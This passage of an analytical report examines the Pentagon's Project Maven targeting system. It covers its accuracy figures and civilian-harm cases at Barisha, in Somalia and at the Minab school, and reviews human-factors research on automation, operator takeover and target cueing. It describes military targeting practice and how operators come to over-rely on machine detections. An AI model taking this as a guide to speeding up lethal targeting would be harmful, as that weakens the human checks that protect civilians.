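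The project began with a $120,000 demonstration, in which a start-up trained a model on unclassified drone video to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The deputy secretary of defense approved the project in April 2017, and by the end of the year the team had installed detectors for special operations forces in Somalia. The operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

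Google, an early partner, withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. "Maven" now refers both to a set of detectors that find objects in drone video, satellite images and other data, and to Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System. The platform displays the detectors' output alongside many other sources. US Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 sources in 2024.

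The platform draws a yellow box around potential targets in a live video feed. A user can check the label, select the target and see which aircraft or weapons could reach it, with the distance, fuel and time each would need. The same user can then order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The manual process was slow, but each transfer gave another person a chance to notice a mistake.

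According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day with them. Manson also warns that people are losing the ability to cross-check its output. One use of these models, according to CSIS, is to look for patterns in thousands of detections. A false detection could then become part of a pattern, where it would be harder to recognise than as a box on a video.

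The latest official figures measure how much Maven is used. A Pentagon official said at a conference in September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley said at the same conference that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran, or about 340 a day. Neither official said how many of those targets analysts had identified correctly.

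### What the accuracy figures mean

Published accuracy figures for Maven and the people it was tested against range from below 10% to 84%, and they rarely come with a definition of accuracy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, reports that the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after the first combat trials began. Kraus, following Manson, says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

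These two figures can both be true. The low-threshold detector in the example finds 90% of relevant objects, even though 52% of its flags are wrong. The 80% might be recall, or the share of correct labels among objects the software had already found. The "more than half" seems to be about precision.

Manson's book also gives the lowest figures. The first generation of models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). In March 2026, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported that accuracy could still drop below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. This is surprisingly far below the 70% from Afghanistan, much of which is also dry and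 dusty. Without knowing the test conditions, an outsider cannot tell whether the difference comes from the weather, the objects or the way the testers counted.

In tests involving the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army formation that did most to develop the Smart System, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. The comparison lacks the figure that matters most for a command post, which is how accurate analysts are with Maven's boxes on the screen. Their accuracy could be above 84% if the detector finds things they overlook, or below it if they accept wrong labels.

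These figures are all probably too old or too vague to describe the detectors used over Iran in 2026. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2017, and Maven's developers have had years of extra data. CSIS says the Smart System can speed up targeting decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but it supports the claim about speed much better than the claim about rigour, for which it gives no error rates.

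### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Probasco claimed in an August 2024 policy brief that about 20 people with Maven matched the 2003 targeting cell and its 2,000 support staff. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The 20 people belonged to the 18th Airborne Corps, which used the system in the Scarlet Dragon series of exercises. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

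The claim is credible as a statement about speed. Before Maven, staff collected data, asked permission and paired weapons with targets by hand, and software can do much of that faster. But the brief doesn't define the "performance" that the 20 people matched, and it doesn't say how many targets either group missed or misidentified, or how many false alarms each raised. The corps's commander judged progress by targeting efficiency. Practice ranges also lack much of what makes identification difficult in war, such as families living next to the target.

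The Army hoped to make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. By 2025, according to Airwars, the head of the agency then running Maven's detectors was saying the system could already reach that rate. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, which is plenty to reject a box drawn around a haystack but too little to find out who is in a house.

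The corps later used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine. Kraus reports that the corps gave Ukraine 70 targets on some days and 267 on the busiest. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could mean that the officer had stopped checking, or that the algorithm's boxes were around obvious tanks and nearly all correct. In a survey experiment, Kahn and colleagues found West Point cadets less prone than the general public to over-rely on an algorithm's advice, but the cadets were not working at this pace.

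### The strike at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, reports that most of the American surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

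A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he had been in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

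On this account, the software detected a vehicle on the road that people had missed, which a tester would score as a hit. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was in identification, because someone took three farm workers for a threat. The label "vehicle" is not evidence of whether the people inside were a threat. The public record does not include what the commander saw, how long the decision took or what other intelligence there was.

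The case suggests how a better detector could lead to more harm. If the observers had overlooked the vehicle, it might have driven on. Finding more objects helps only if people also have the time and evidence to identify them, and during a raid they may have little of either. But if the person in the bushes in the earlier raid had been armed, detecting that person could have saved the soldiers nearby.

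### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. In November 2026, Airwars published its investigation jointly with The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's summary gives these counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
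| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike. Maven could have increased the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, and it could have increased the deaths per strike, since a wrong detection could have led to a wrong strike.

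But US policy changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required commanders to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The rules had also changed earlier, when the Obama administration widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, as The War Horse notes.

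A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the looser rules. If the rules alone would have raised the deaths to 100, Maven would have prevented 21 of them. If the rules alone would have raised deaths to only 60, Maven or some other change would account for the other 19. The counts are equally consistent with both possibilities. The Intercept accepts that other factors contributed, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from the cases available.

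Counting "after" strikes from Maven's arrival in December 2017 is also a problem, because the operators disconnected it and Kraus does not say when they began to find it useful. Some of those strikes therefore probably took place while nobody was using the software. Commanders may also have used it for some missions and not others, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which.

The death counts are disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars bases its figures on local reports, and took much of its information on strikes before 2019 from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (Airwars, *US Forces in Somalia*). If the two groups searched for reports differently, that could account for part of the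 change in recorded deaths, though it seems unlikely to explain a threefold rise.

The investigation's claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia is better supported. Maven's supporters have argued that it would reduce harm. After a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team said the ten would have lived if the military had adopted the technology sooner. That is possible, and the strike shows that people make terrible identification errors unaided. But neither this claim nor the claim that Maven caused deaths in Somalia rests on a comparison of outcomes with and without Maven.

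A useful study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. It would need records of when people used Maven, which may not exist. In February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped find the threats. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. When Airwars asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

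### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. The newsletter's headline goes further than the officials did, since AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon had published nothing.

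The military opened an investigation into the strike on a school in Iran in March and interviewed service members involved, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Most public information about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

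Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This denial and the officials' account can both be true, because "AI was to blame" could refer to different failures.

A classifier makes an error if it labels a current image of a school as, say, a barracks. Better training might prevent that error, but not one caused by stale data. If a building was a barracks when a satellite photographed it and later became a school, even a flawless detector would label the old image a barracks. It would probably give that label a high score, because the score measures how well the pixels fit the label and doesn't depend on the image's age. The remedy is a newer image, or at least a display that makes the date obvious.

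Either case involves human decisions. Someone chose to treat the building as a target, and others reviewed or approved that choice. Whoever cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians also made a decision, possibly long before anyone selected this target. "Over-reliance on AI" describes a human decision too, because it means that people let the system's output replace a check they should have made. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar who was once a US Navy intelligence officer, argues more generally that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them.

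The press accounts mainly describe old data and missing checks, and none reports that a detector mislabelled the school. This supports Palantir's denial in its narrow sense, but the platform's design could still have contributed. A system that combines many sources into one map can make a years-old entry look as current as this morning's video. A system that proposes targets faster than people can check them makes it more likely that nobody will look up the date. To tell these failures apart, investigators would need the date of each image, the label and score the software gave it, any warnings on the screen, and how long each person spent on the target before approving it.

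## How automation changes workload and the ability to take over

A classifier does work that people used to do, which sometimes makes an operator's watch easier. But the software also creates work of its own, and commanders may use the saved time to assign operators more tracks or to reduce crews. When the software fails at a task, an operator still has to take it over. Researchers call this takeover "return to manual."

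### From searching to supervising

McFadden compared two versions of three jobs in a ship's operations room, one with little automation and one with software that detects, tracks and fuses data from several sensors. The second version was partly a forecast.

| Job | With little automation | With automatic detection, tracking and fusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor operator | Searches incoming data, follows possible targets and reports them | Watches the software's contacts, compares them with the tactical picture, removes false alarms |
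| Track supervisor | Adds contacts to the display, updates them and works out which reports belong together | Watches the fused picture and queries the system about contacts and sources |
| Warfare director | Coordinates the picture, recommends classifications, briefs the command | Watches the fused picture, recommends classifications, briefs the command |

In the older arrangement, all three people worked closely with the data at their own level. In the newer one, the track supervisor may still be able to call up the sensor data but has no duty to evaluate it. McFadden expected the amount of checking to depend on how much effort the system required and how much the supervisor trusted it. Navies might also merge the supervisor's job with the director's. A fairly junior sensor operator, or a director who may not have time, would then have to check the sources.

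Canada began developing data fusion for its Halifax-class frigates in 2000. Matthews and colleagues report that the necessary knowledge about operators did not yet exist, so the project had to produce it, including a concept of how people would take part in the fusion.

Automation also creates new loads for the people who run it, as *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* points out. In an operations room, those people may have to:

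- review each flag and dismiss the false ones
- look for objects that the software has not flagged
- compare a label with evidence the software lacks, such as a radio call
- adjust thresholds and decide which tracks to hand over to the software
- remember what the system is currently doing by itself
- correct a wrong label, including on other ships that have received it
- take over when the software fails, and hand the task back afterwards

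Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, ran three experiments with 40 participants each on a simulation that required several tasks at once. Participants' workload stayed raised for a time after a task switched between manual and automatic control.

Operators may not want the extra work, even when it improves the result. In one of the Canadian laboratory experiments, software added new targets and followed existing ones. Performance was slightly better with a low detection threshold and a moderately reliable tracker, but this combination gave participants more to correct and took up more of their time. When participants could choose the settings, most chose few false alarms and steadily updated tracks. They left the ordinary tracks to the software and searched for faint targets by hand. Operators may turn off a feature that is meant to keep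 them involved by giving them more to do.

Automation may also erode operators' skills over time. The Canadian laboratory hired the consultancy Klein Associates to look for ways data fusion could harm a command team. The consultants argued that operators who rarely look at raw data stop learning what normal and abnormal patterns look like, and that novices learn more slowly. They also argued that messages between computers replace spoken reports, which the whole room hears. The consultants were deliberately critical and relied on earlier research and their experience with US military systems, not on a test of the Canadian software.

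McFadden's experiments give this worry only limited support. People who first learned to track targets by hand did no better in the long run than people who had the automatic tracker from the start. They did worse at first, because the tracker gave the other group time to develop strategies for finding faint targets. Other studies that McFadden cites found that people with substantial manual experience catch more of the automation's errors. A few laboratory sessions probably can't show how a sailor's skill changes over several years at sea.

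### Where the saved effort goes

A rough measure of how busy operators are is the share of their time that the tracks take up:

share of time = (tracks per hour × seconds per track) ÷ (operators × 3,600)

Take an invented operations room where sorting a track by hand needs 60 seconds of someone's attention and checking a classifier's label needs 25.

| | Tracks per hour | Operators | Share of time with the classifier | Share of time by hand |
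| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original room | 120 | 4 | 21% | 50% |
| Half the crew | 120 | 2 | 42% | 100% |
| Half the crew, twice the tracks | 240 | 2 | 83% | 200% |

At first, the classifier cuts each operator's workload from 50% to 21%. If the navy then halves the crew and sends the ship somewhere with twice the traffic, the two remaining operators are busier than the original four were without a classifier. They also can't take over if the classifier fails, however skilled or alert they are, because doing the work by hand would take 200% of their time. The original four could have gone back to sorting by hand and still been idle half the time.

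Navies do use the saved effort in both of these ways. McFadden's reasons for automating include smaller crews, more sensitive sensors and a shift towards coastal waters, where there are more contacts and more noise.

Giving one operator more drones can use up the workload savings from automation even faster. In the experiment in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants supervised several drones with software that let them manage groups instead of individual aircraft. They found three drones relatively manageable and more than six harder. The researchers attribute this mainly to interactions between the aircraft, which they say grow exponentially. The number of pairs grows more slowly than that, but it still rises from 3 with three drones to 15 with six.

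In the Canadian tracking experiments, participants used the automatic tracker more as the number of targets rose, whether or not it was very reliable. With few targets, participants who were good at tracking by hand used even a reliable tracker less. Giving operators more tracks could therefore make them depend on a tool they would otherwise use selectively.

### Better routine work, weaker takeover

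In the best-known summary of the evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They found that more automation tends to improve routine performance and lower workload, but weakens operators' situation awareness and their ability to take over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

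Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if an outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

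| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after taking over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The best-supported finding is that automation improves routine performance. The evidence that it reduces workload is much weaker, since workload ratings fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation to automation in four. Awareness fell in five, rose in two and showed no relation in four.

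These correlations measure how consistently an outcome moves in one direction, not how far, so a designer can't learn from −0.34 whether taking over requires an extra second or an extra minute. Because non-significant differences are counted as ties, an experiment with too few participants also looks the same as one where automation had no effect.

Onnasch and colleagues found a sharper trade-off between routine performance and takeover when software went from analysing information to recommending or taking an action. In a command system, this is roughly the difference between labelling a track "military jet" and proposing to engage it. Among the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this boundary, more automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse takeover (−0.90). The researchers argue that people who must choose an action themselves have to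 work through the situation, so they understand it better when the software fails. This is plausible, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, both by the same Berlin group.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment on weapon release. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, while the pilot kept control of the weapon. Tracking error was highest with no automation, but pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. For this reason, the paper recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot. The faster responses suggest that the pilots were more alert, but they do not show that the pilots would have noticed if the computer had identified the wrong target.

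### Whether the pattern holds for trained crews

Most of the people in those 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the experiments used anyone else, and that these four give the trade-off little support:

- Military personnel did worse at routine work with more automation, on a drone-routing task outside their expertise.
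- Active-duty personnel in a futuristic scenario showed no change in routine performance or awareness.
- Air traffic controllers showed no change on any measure, including takeover.
- Airline pilots in a full simulator did better at routine work with more automation, and the experiment supplied no data on the other outcomes.

Only the controllers' experiment measured takeover, so the four experiments neither show that the pattern holds for professionals nor rule it out. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that it may predict performance on simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they criticize Onnasch and colleagues for not warning readers against applying it to complex work.

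They also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale control-room simulator, comparing four degrees of automation for the plant's operating procedures. Routine performance and workload showed no relation to the degree of automation. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The improvement was large (a partial eta-squared of 0.30, meaning that automation accounted for 30% of the variation left after removing other measured effects). This may be because operators who no longer had to carry out each step could spend more time looking at the plant.

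Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, presented the nuclear study as a test of the model in realistic work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the simulation, the measures and the results could not support such a strong conclusion.

The reply is persuasive partly because a proper test would be demanding. The software has to fail at a task the operators have left to it, and the researchers have to measure how quickly and how well the operators recover. Good awareness while the software is working is encouraging, but it doesn't replace that measurement. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary of the nuclear study in their earlier paper listed no takeover result.

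Jamieson and Skraaning also have a broader objection, which the reply does not resolve. They doubt that "more" and "less" automation are useful descriptions of complex systems. They cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and then abandoned them. Pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not form a single scale. A warship can likewise combine automatic tracking with manual identification of some tracks and automatic identification of others.

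Their doubts are long-standing. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists simulator studies going back to 1997, most of them in the research control room of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

Nuclear operators regularly practise for equipment failures, and that practice may protect them. A naval crew that drills for the loss of its classifier could resemble those operators, while a crew that has only used a working classifier could be closer to the students. None of the experiments compared two such crews.

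### Classifying contacts from a submarine

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested the trade-off on work much closer to a naval operator's, although their participants were mostly students. In their simulated submarine task, participants watch how contacts move over time, classify them, and mark when each one passes nearest to the submarine (its closest point of approach).

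*Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* summarises an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which some participants had automatic guide lines to help them recognise behaviour typical of an adversary. The aid improved classification and judgements of the closest point of approach, but participants scored lower on a standard measure of situation awareness. The benefit for closest-approach judgements was not consistent between comparisons of separate groups and comparisons of the same people with and without the aid.

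*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2020) compared software that only gathered and analysed information with software that recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Recommendations improved performance and lowered workload more than analysis alone did. Both forms of support hurt performance on a task that the software did not cover, but participants could return to manual control with either. In this study, recommendations therefore did not make it harder to take over than analysis alone did, contrary to what the meta-analysis would suggest.

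A later experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2021), included software that acted by itself. One group had no automation, a second received recommended actions, and a third had software that classified contacts and marked closest approaches automatically. Late in the task, the software recommended a wrong classification to the second group and made one for the third.

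Until then, automatic action looked like the best option. Performance on the automated tasks was perfect because the software did them, and workload was lower than with no automation. Participants showed no loss of situation awareness and did no worse on the task they still did by hand. Recommendations also lowered workload and improved performance, but participants did somewhat worse on the manual task.

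The difference appeared when the software made its error. Participants with automatic action were less likely to notice it than those with recommendations, and immediately afterwards they classified contacts less accurately than participants who had never had automation. They did not show a general inability to do the job by hand. This may be because a recommendation makes the operator look at each contact at least briefly, whereas automatic classification does not.

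This result distinguishes noticing that the software is wrong from doing the task well once one knows, two abilities that the term "takeover" tends to combine. An operator may keep the second and still fail at the first. Practice in manual classification would do little for a crew that fails to notice wrong labels. The result applies most directly to systems such as Aegis and Patriot when they assign identities without asking an operator, though a single late error in a student experiment can't show how often a trained crew would miss one.

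### A twelve-second delay

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues at the same university used a larger sample to measure the delay in taking over. They gave 204 undergraduates, in two groups of 102, a simulated air traffic control task. Participants accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off on the way out, and prevented conflicts, where two aircraft would otherwise pass too close together. The sector typically contained eight aircraft at once.

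In the group with less automation, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so participants had to judge which ones to separate. In the group with more automation, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Each participant worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts in total. The software handled 24 correctly and, without warning, missed the same six in both groups.

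Participants with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts the software had missed. The standardised difference was 0.46, so if response times followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of these participants would be slower than the average participant with less automation. Both groups resolved about as many of the missed conflicts, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

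Participants with more automation rated their workload lower, as expected, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08), and their fatigue was about the same. They trusted the automation considerably more. Participants with less automation responded faster to real conflicts, but they also raised more false alarms by trying to separate aircraft that would have passed safely.

A 12-second delay would take up most of the roughly 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues gave as the time for vetoing a Patriot launch. The 12-second figure can't be applied directly to that setting, because the length of a delay depends on how quickly events unfold and how visible the failure is. The experiment also had no group working entirely by hand during the scored scenarios, so it can show that one form of automation led to slower takeover than another, but not that either was worse than no automation.

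Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether an operator's state predicts a poor takeover. The simulation paused every three minutes, and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The odds of resolving a missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75 for each point that workload rose above a participant's own average, and by a factor of 1.40 for each point that fatigue did. The odds were 1.36 times higher for each one-point rise in trust.

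In this experiment, people missed more when they felt busier than usual, and McFadden's participants likewise tended to miss tracking errors while busy searching for new targets. These results fit poorly with a popular explanation of slow takeovers, that automation leaves people with so little to do that their attention drifts. Boredom may still matter on a quiet night watch, which a paid experiment with an aircraft arriving every few moments does not reproduce.

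The finding on trust reversed the same research group's 2022 result. In the 2022 study, 102 students used the version with more automation. Increased trust predicted slower takeovers, by almost 10 seconds per point among students who already trusted the software highly. Increased fatigue predicted faster takeovers, but only among students who were less tired than average. The 2025 experiment replicated neither result among the 102 students who used the same automation.

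Griffiths and colleagues could not identify a clear cause. The two samples were similar in age and gender, and takeover speed and accuracy were about the same. Participants in the newer study had done an extra hour of conflict detection beforehand and reported more fatigue and workload, which might have hidden the earlier fatigue effect. Chance is another possible explanation. The main analysis of the 2025 data used 24 tests, covering four states tested in three ways against two outcomes, so about one test would reach significance by chance even if no state predicted either outcome. Four of the tests did, which suggests that at least some of the relationships are real but does not show which ones.

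Higher trust could also mean different things in the two studies. People who have learned when the software fails may report more trust and be better prepared for a failure, while others may trust it because they have stopped checking it. A single rating from 1 to 10 can't distinguish these two kinds of trust.

Among participants who used the more automated version, none of the three states measured in both studies (workload, fatigue and trust) predicted takeover the same way in each. This is a problem for automation meant to adjust to the operator, because it needs a reliable warning sign. The review *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* cautions that even a credible measurement of an operator does not necessarily predict harm.

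## Why operators miss what the machine does not flag

In the submarine experiments, students who left classification to the software were less likely to notice when it mislabelled a contact. Operators can see a wrong label and question it, but when software misses a target altogether, they have to find it without a marker. Failing to do so is an omission error. Automatic target cueing, which marks possible targets on a display, helps people find the marked targets faster but can make them worse at finding unmarked ones.

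### How the misses add up

An operator and a machine can miss a target together in two ways. The machine may fail to flag it and the operator may not find it either, or the machine may flag it and the operator may reject the cue. Let m be the machine's miss rate, u the operator's miss rate on targets the machine has not flagged, and r the rate at which the operator rejects correct cues. Then:

team miss rate = m × u + (1 − m) × r

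In a hypothetical case, a machine misses 10% of targets. Its operator rejects 5% of the machine's correct cues and would miss 20% of targets without the machine.

| How the operator treats unmarked areas | u | Missed by both | Flagged but rejected | Team miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches as well as when working alone | 20% | 2% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Searches less carefully | 60% | 6% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
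| Never looks beyond the cues | 100% | 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% |

Even the operator who never looks beyond the cues does better with the machine than alone, as long as the machine misses less than about 16% of targets. Below that rate, omission errors are not in themselves a reason to switch the software off. But if a detector moves to unfamiliar terrain and its miss rate climbs to 30%, this operator and the machine together miss 33.5% of targets. With an operator whose u is 60%, the team misses 21.5%, slightly more than that operator would miss alone.

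A high u does not prove that the machine has made the operator careless. The 20% for the unaided operator is an average over easy and hard targets, and the targets a machine misses are probably harder than average, since faint or half-hidden objects are difficult for both software and people. An operator might miss 60% of those even without the machine. To attribute the misses to the machine, researchers have to compare how often people find similar uncued targets with and without cues elsewhere on the display.

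### What people overlook beside a cue

Cueing can speed up visual search. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022) asked participants wearing a see-through headset to find one toy-brick model among 32 spread around half a room. The 24 people whose data they analysed took 10.2 seconds on average without help and 4.9 seconds when the headset showed an arrow pointing to the target. Errors fell from 18.8% to 7.3%, though this difference was only just statistically significant. The arrow was always right and the target was always there, so the experiment could not reveal any harm from trusting the arrow. Warden and colleagues suspected that some participants followed it without checking that the object matched.

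In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested whether people miss targets that a machine does not flag. Eight Army personnel and eight civilians wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. An arrow on the display pointed to every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers. The cleanest comparison was between cued and uncued mines, and participants found the cued ones much faster.

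In about one trial in ten, the researchers also placed a nuclear device near a tank or a soldier. They never cued it, but they gave it more contrast than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority. Participants found almost all the expected targets, but they found the device 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier and 53% when it was near a cued tank.

Yeh and colleagues interpreted this as the cue drawing attention away from the rest of the scene. The design allows a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Each trial ended once the participant reported one target. Uncued soldiers took longer to find, so participants searched more terrain and had more chances to come across the device first. When the target was a tank, the arrow led them to it within seconds. They may have missed the device because they stopped searching sooner, even if the cue did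 not narrow their attention.

Cues can also obstruct the operator's view. In later studies that Warden and colleagues review, symbols drawn over the scene made small uncued targets harder to detect. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) again found that cues drew attention away from unexpected targets, and that the size of this effect depended on how reliable the cues were.

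More recent experiments suggest that how much cues impair detection of an uncued target depends on how surprising the target is. Nicoll (2024), in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, built a video game in which participants watched an area and clicked on any threat they saw. Some participants had cues for the common threats, but nobody had a cue for the rare one. In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and each person played both with and without cues. Cues improved performance on the common threats, and there was only a general trend towards missing more of the rare ones.

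In the second experiment, the rare threat appeared once per person, and people with cues missed it more often than people without them, even when the cues carried no useful information. In a third experiment, in virtual reality, informative cues had the same effect, but people with uninformative cues performed much like people with none. Nicoll concluded that relevant cues narrow attention, while irrelevant ones add clutter that does harm only in some settings.

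*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony and colleagues, 2022) reports a US Army experiment in which highlighting people on a display did not clearly make serving soldiers worse at a second task. Forty soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality and judged from camouflage whether an approaching soldier was friend or enemy. They also had to report a civilian appearing in a nearby window. In some blocks of trials, the display put a box or a soft glow around the approaching soldier, and wrongly around three or four bystanders at a time. Participants reported the civilian 87.5% of the time overall, with no notable difference with or without the overlays.

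But the civilian was hard to miss. The figure kept moving, used only four windows and appeared in about 80% of trials, and Gardony and colleagues suggest that participants had come to expect it. The overlays also did not help participants spot the approaching soldier sooner, so they may have drawn little attention. Together with Nicoll's first experiment, the result suggests that people can handle cues and a second search at the same time if the second search regularly finds something. A watch at sea, where the unflagged threat may never come, is closer to the experiments where cueing did harm.

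### Why the search stops early

People searching a large area decide when to stop partly based on how often they find something. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes naval operators who inspect sonar images of the seabed for threats and often get through an entire dataset without encountering one. Earlier laboratory work reviewed in the paper found that people are more likely to end a search too soon when targets are rare.

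A good classifier makes targets rarer among the tracks it leaves unflagged. In the ship example from the start of the report, about one track in 100 was hostile overall, but only one in 951 of the unflagged tracks was. With a 99% hit rate, it would be about one in 9,500. At a minute per track, examining all 951 would take almost 16 hours. An operator may reasonably give up on that search to spend the time on more useful work.

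In the team's formula, u is therefore likely to rise as m falls. Suppose engineers cut the machine's miss rate from 10% to 5%, and the operator responds by no longer looking at unmarked areas, so u rises from 60% to 100%. The team's miss rate falls only from 10.5% to 9.75%. Anyone who assumed u would stay at 60% would have expected 7.75%.

People also look less hard for a second target once they have found the first, an effect psychologists call satisfaction of search. A cue makes this more likely because it supplies the first find quickly. If two small boats approach a frigate and the software flags one, the operator may feel that the search has succeeded before finding the other. Gardony and colleagues cite studies of medical imaging in which software that marks suspicious spots led diagnosticians to stop searching too early, especially when disease was rare.

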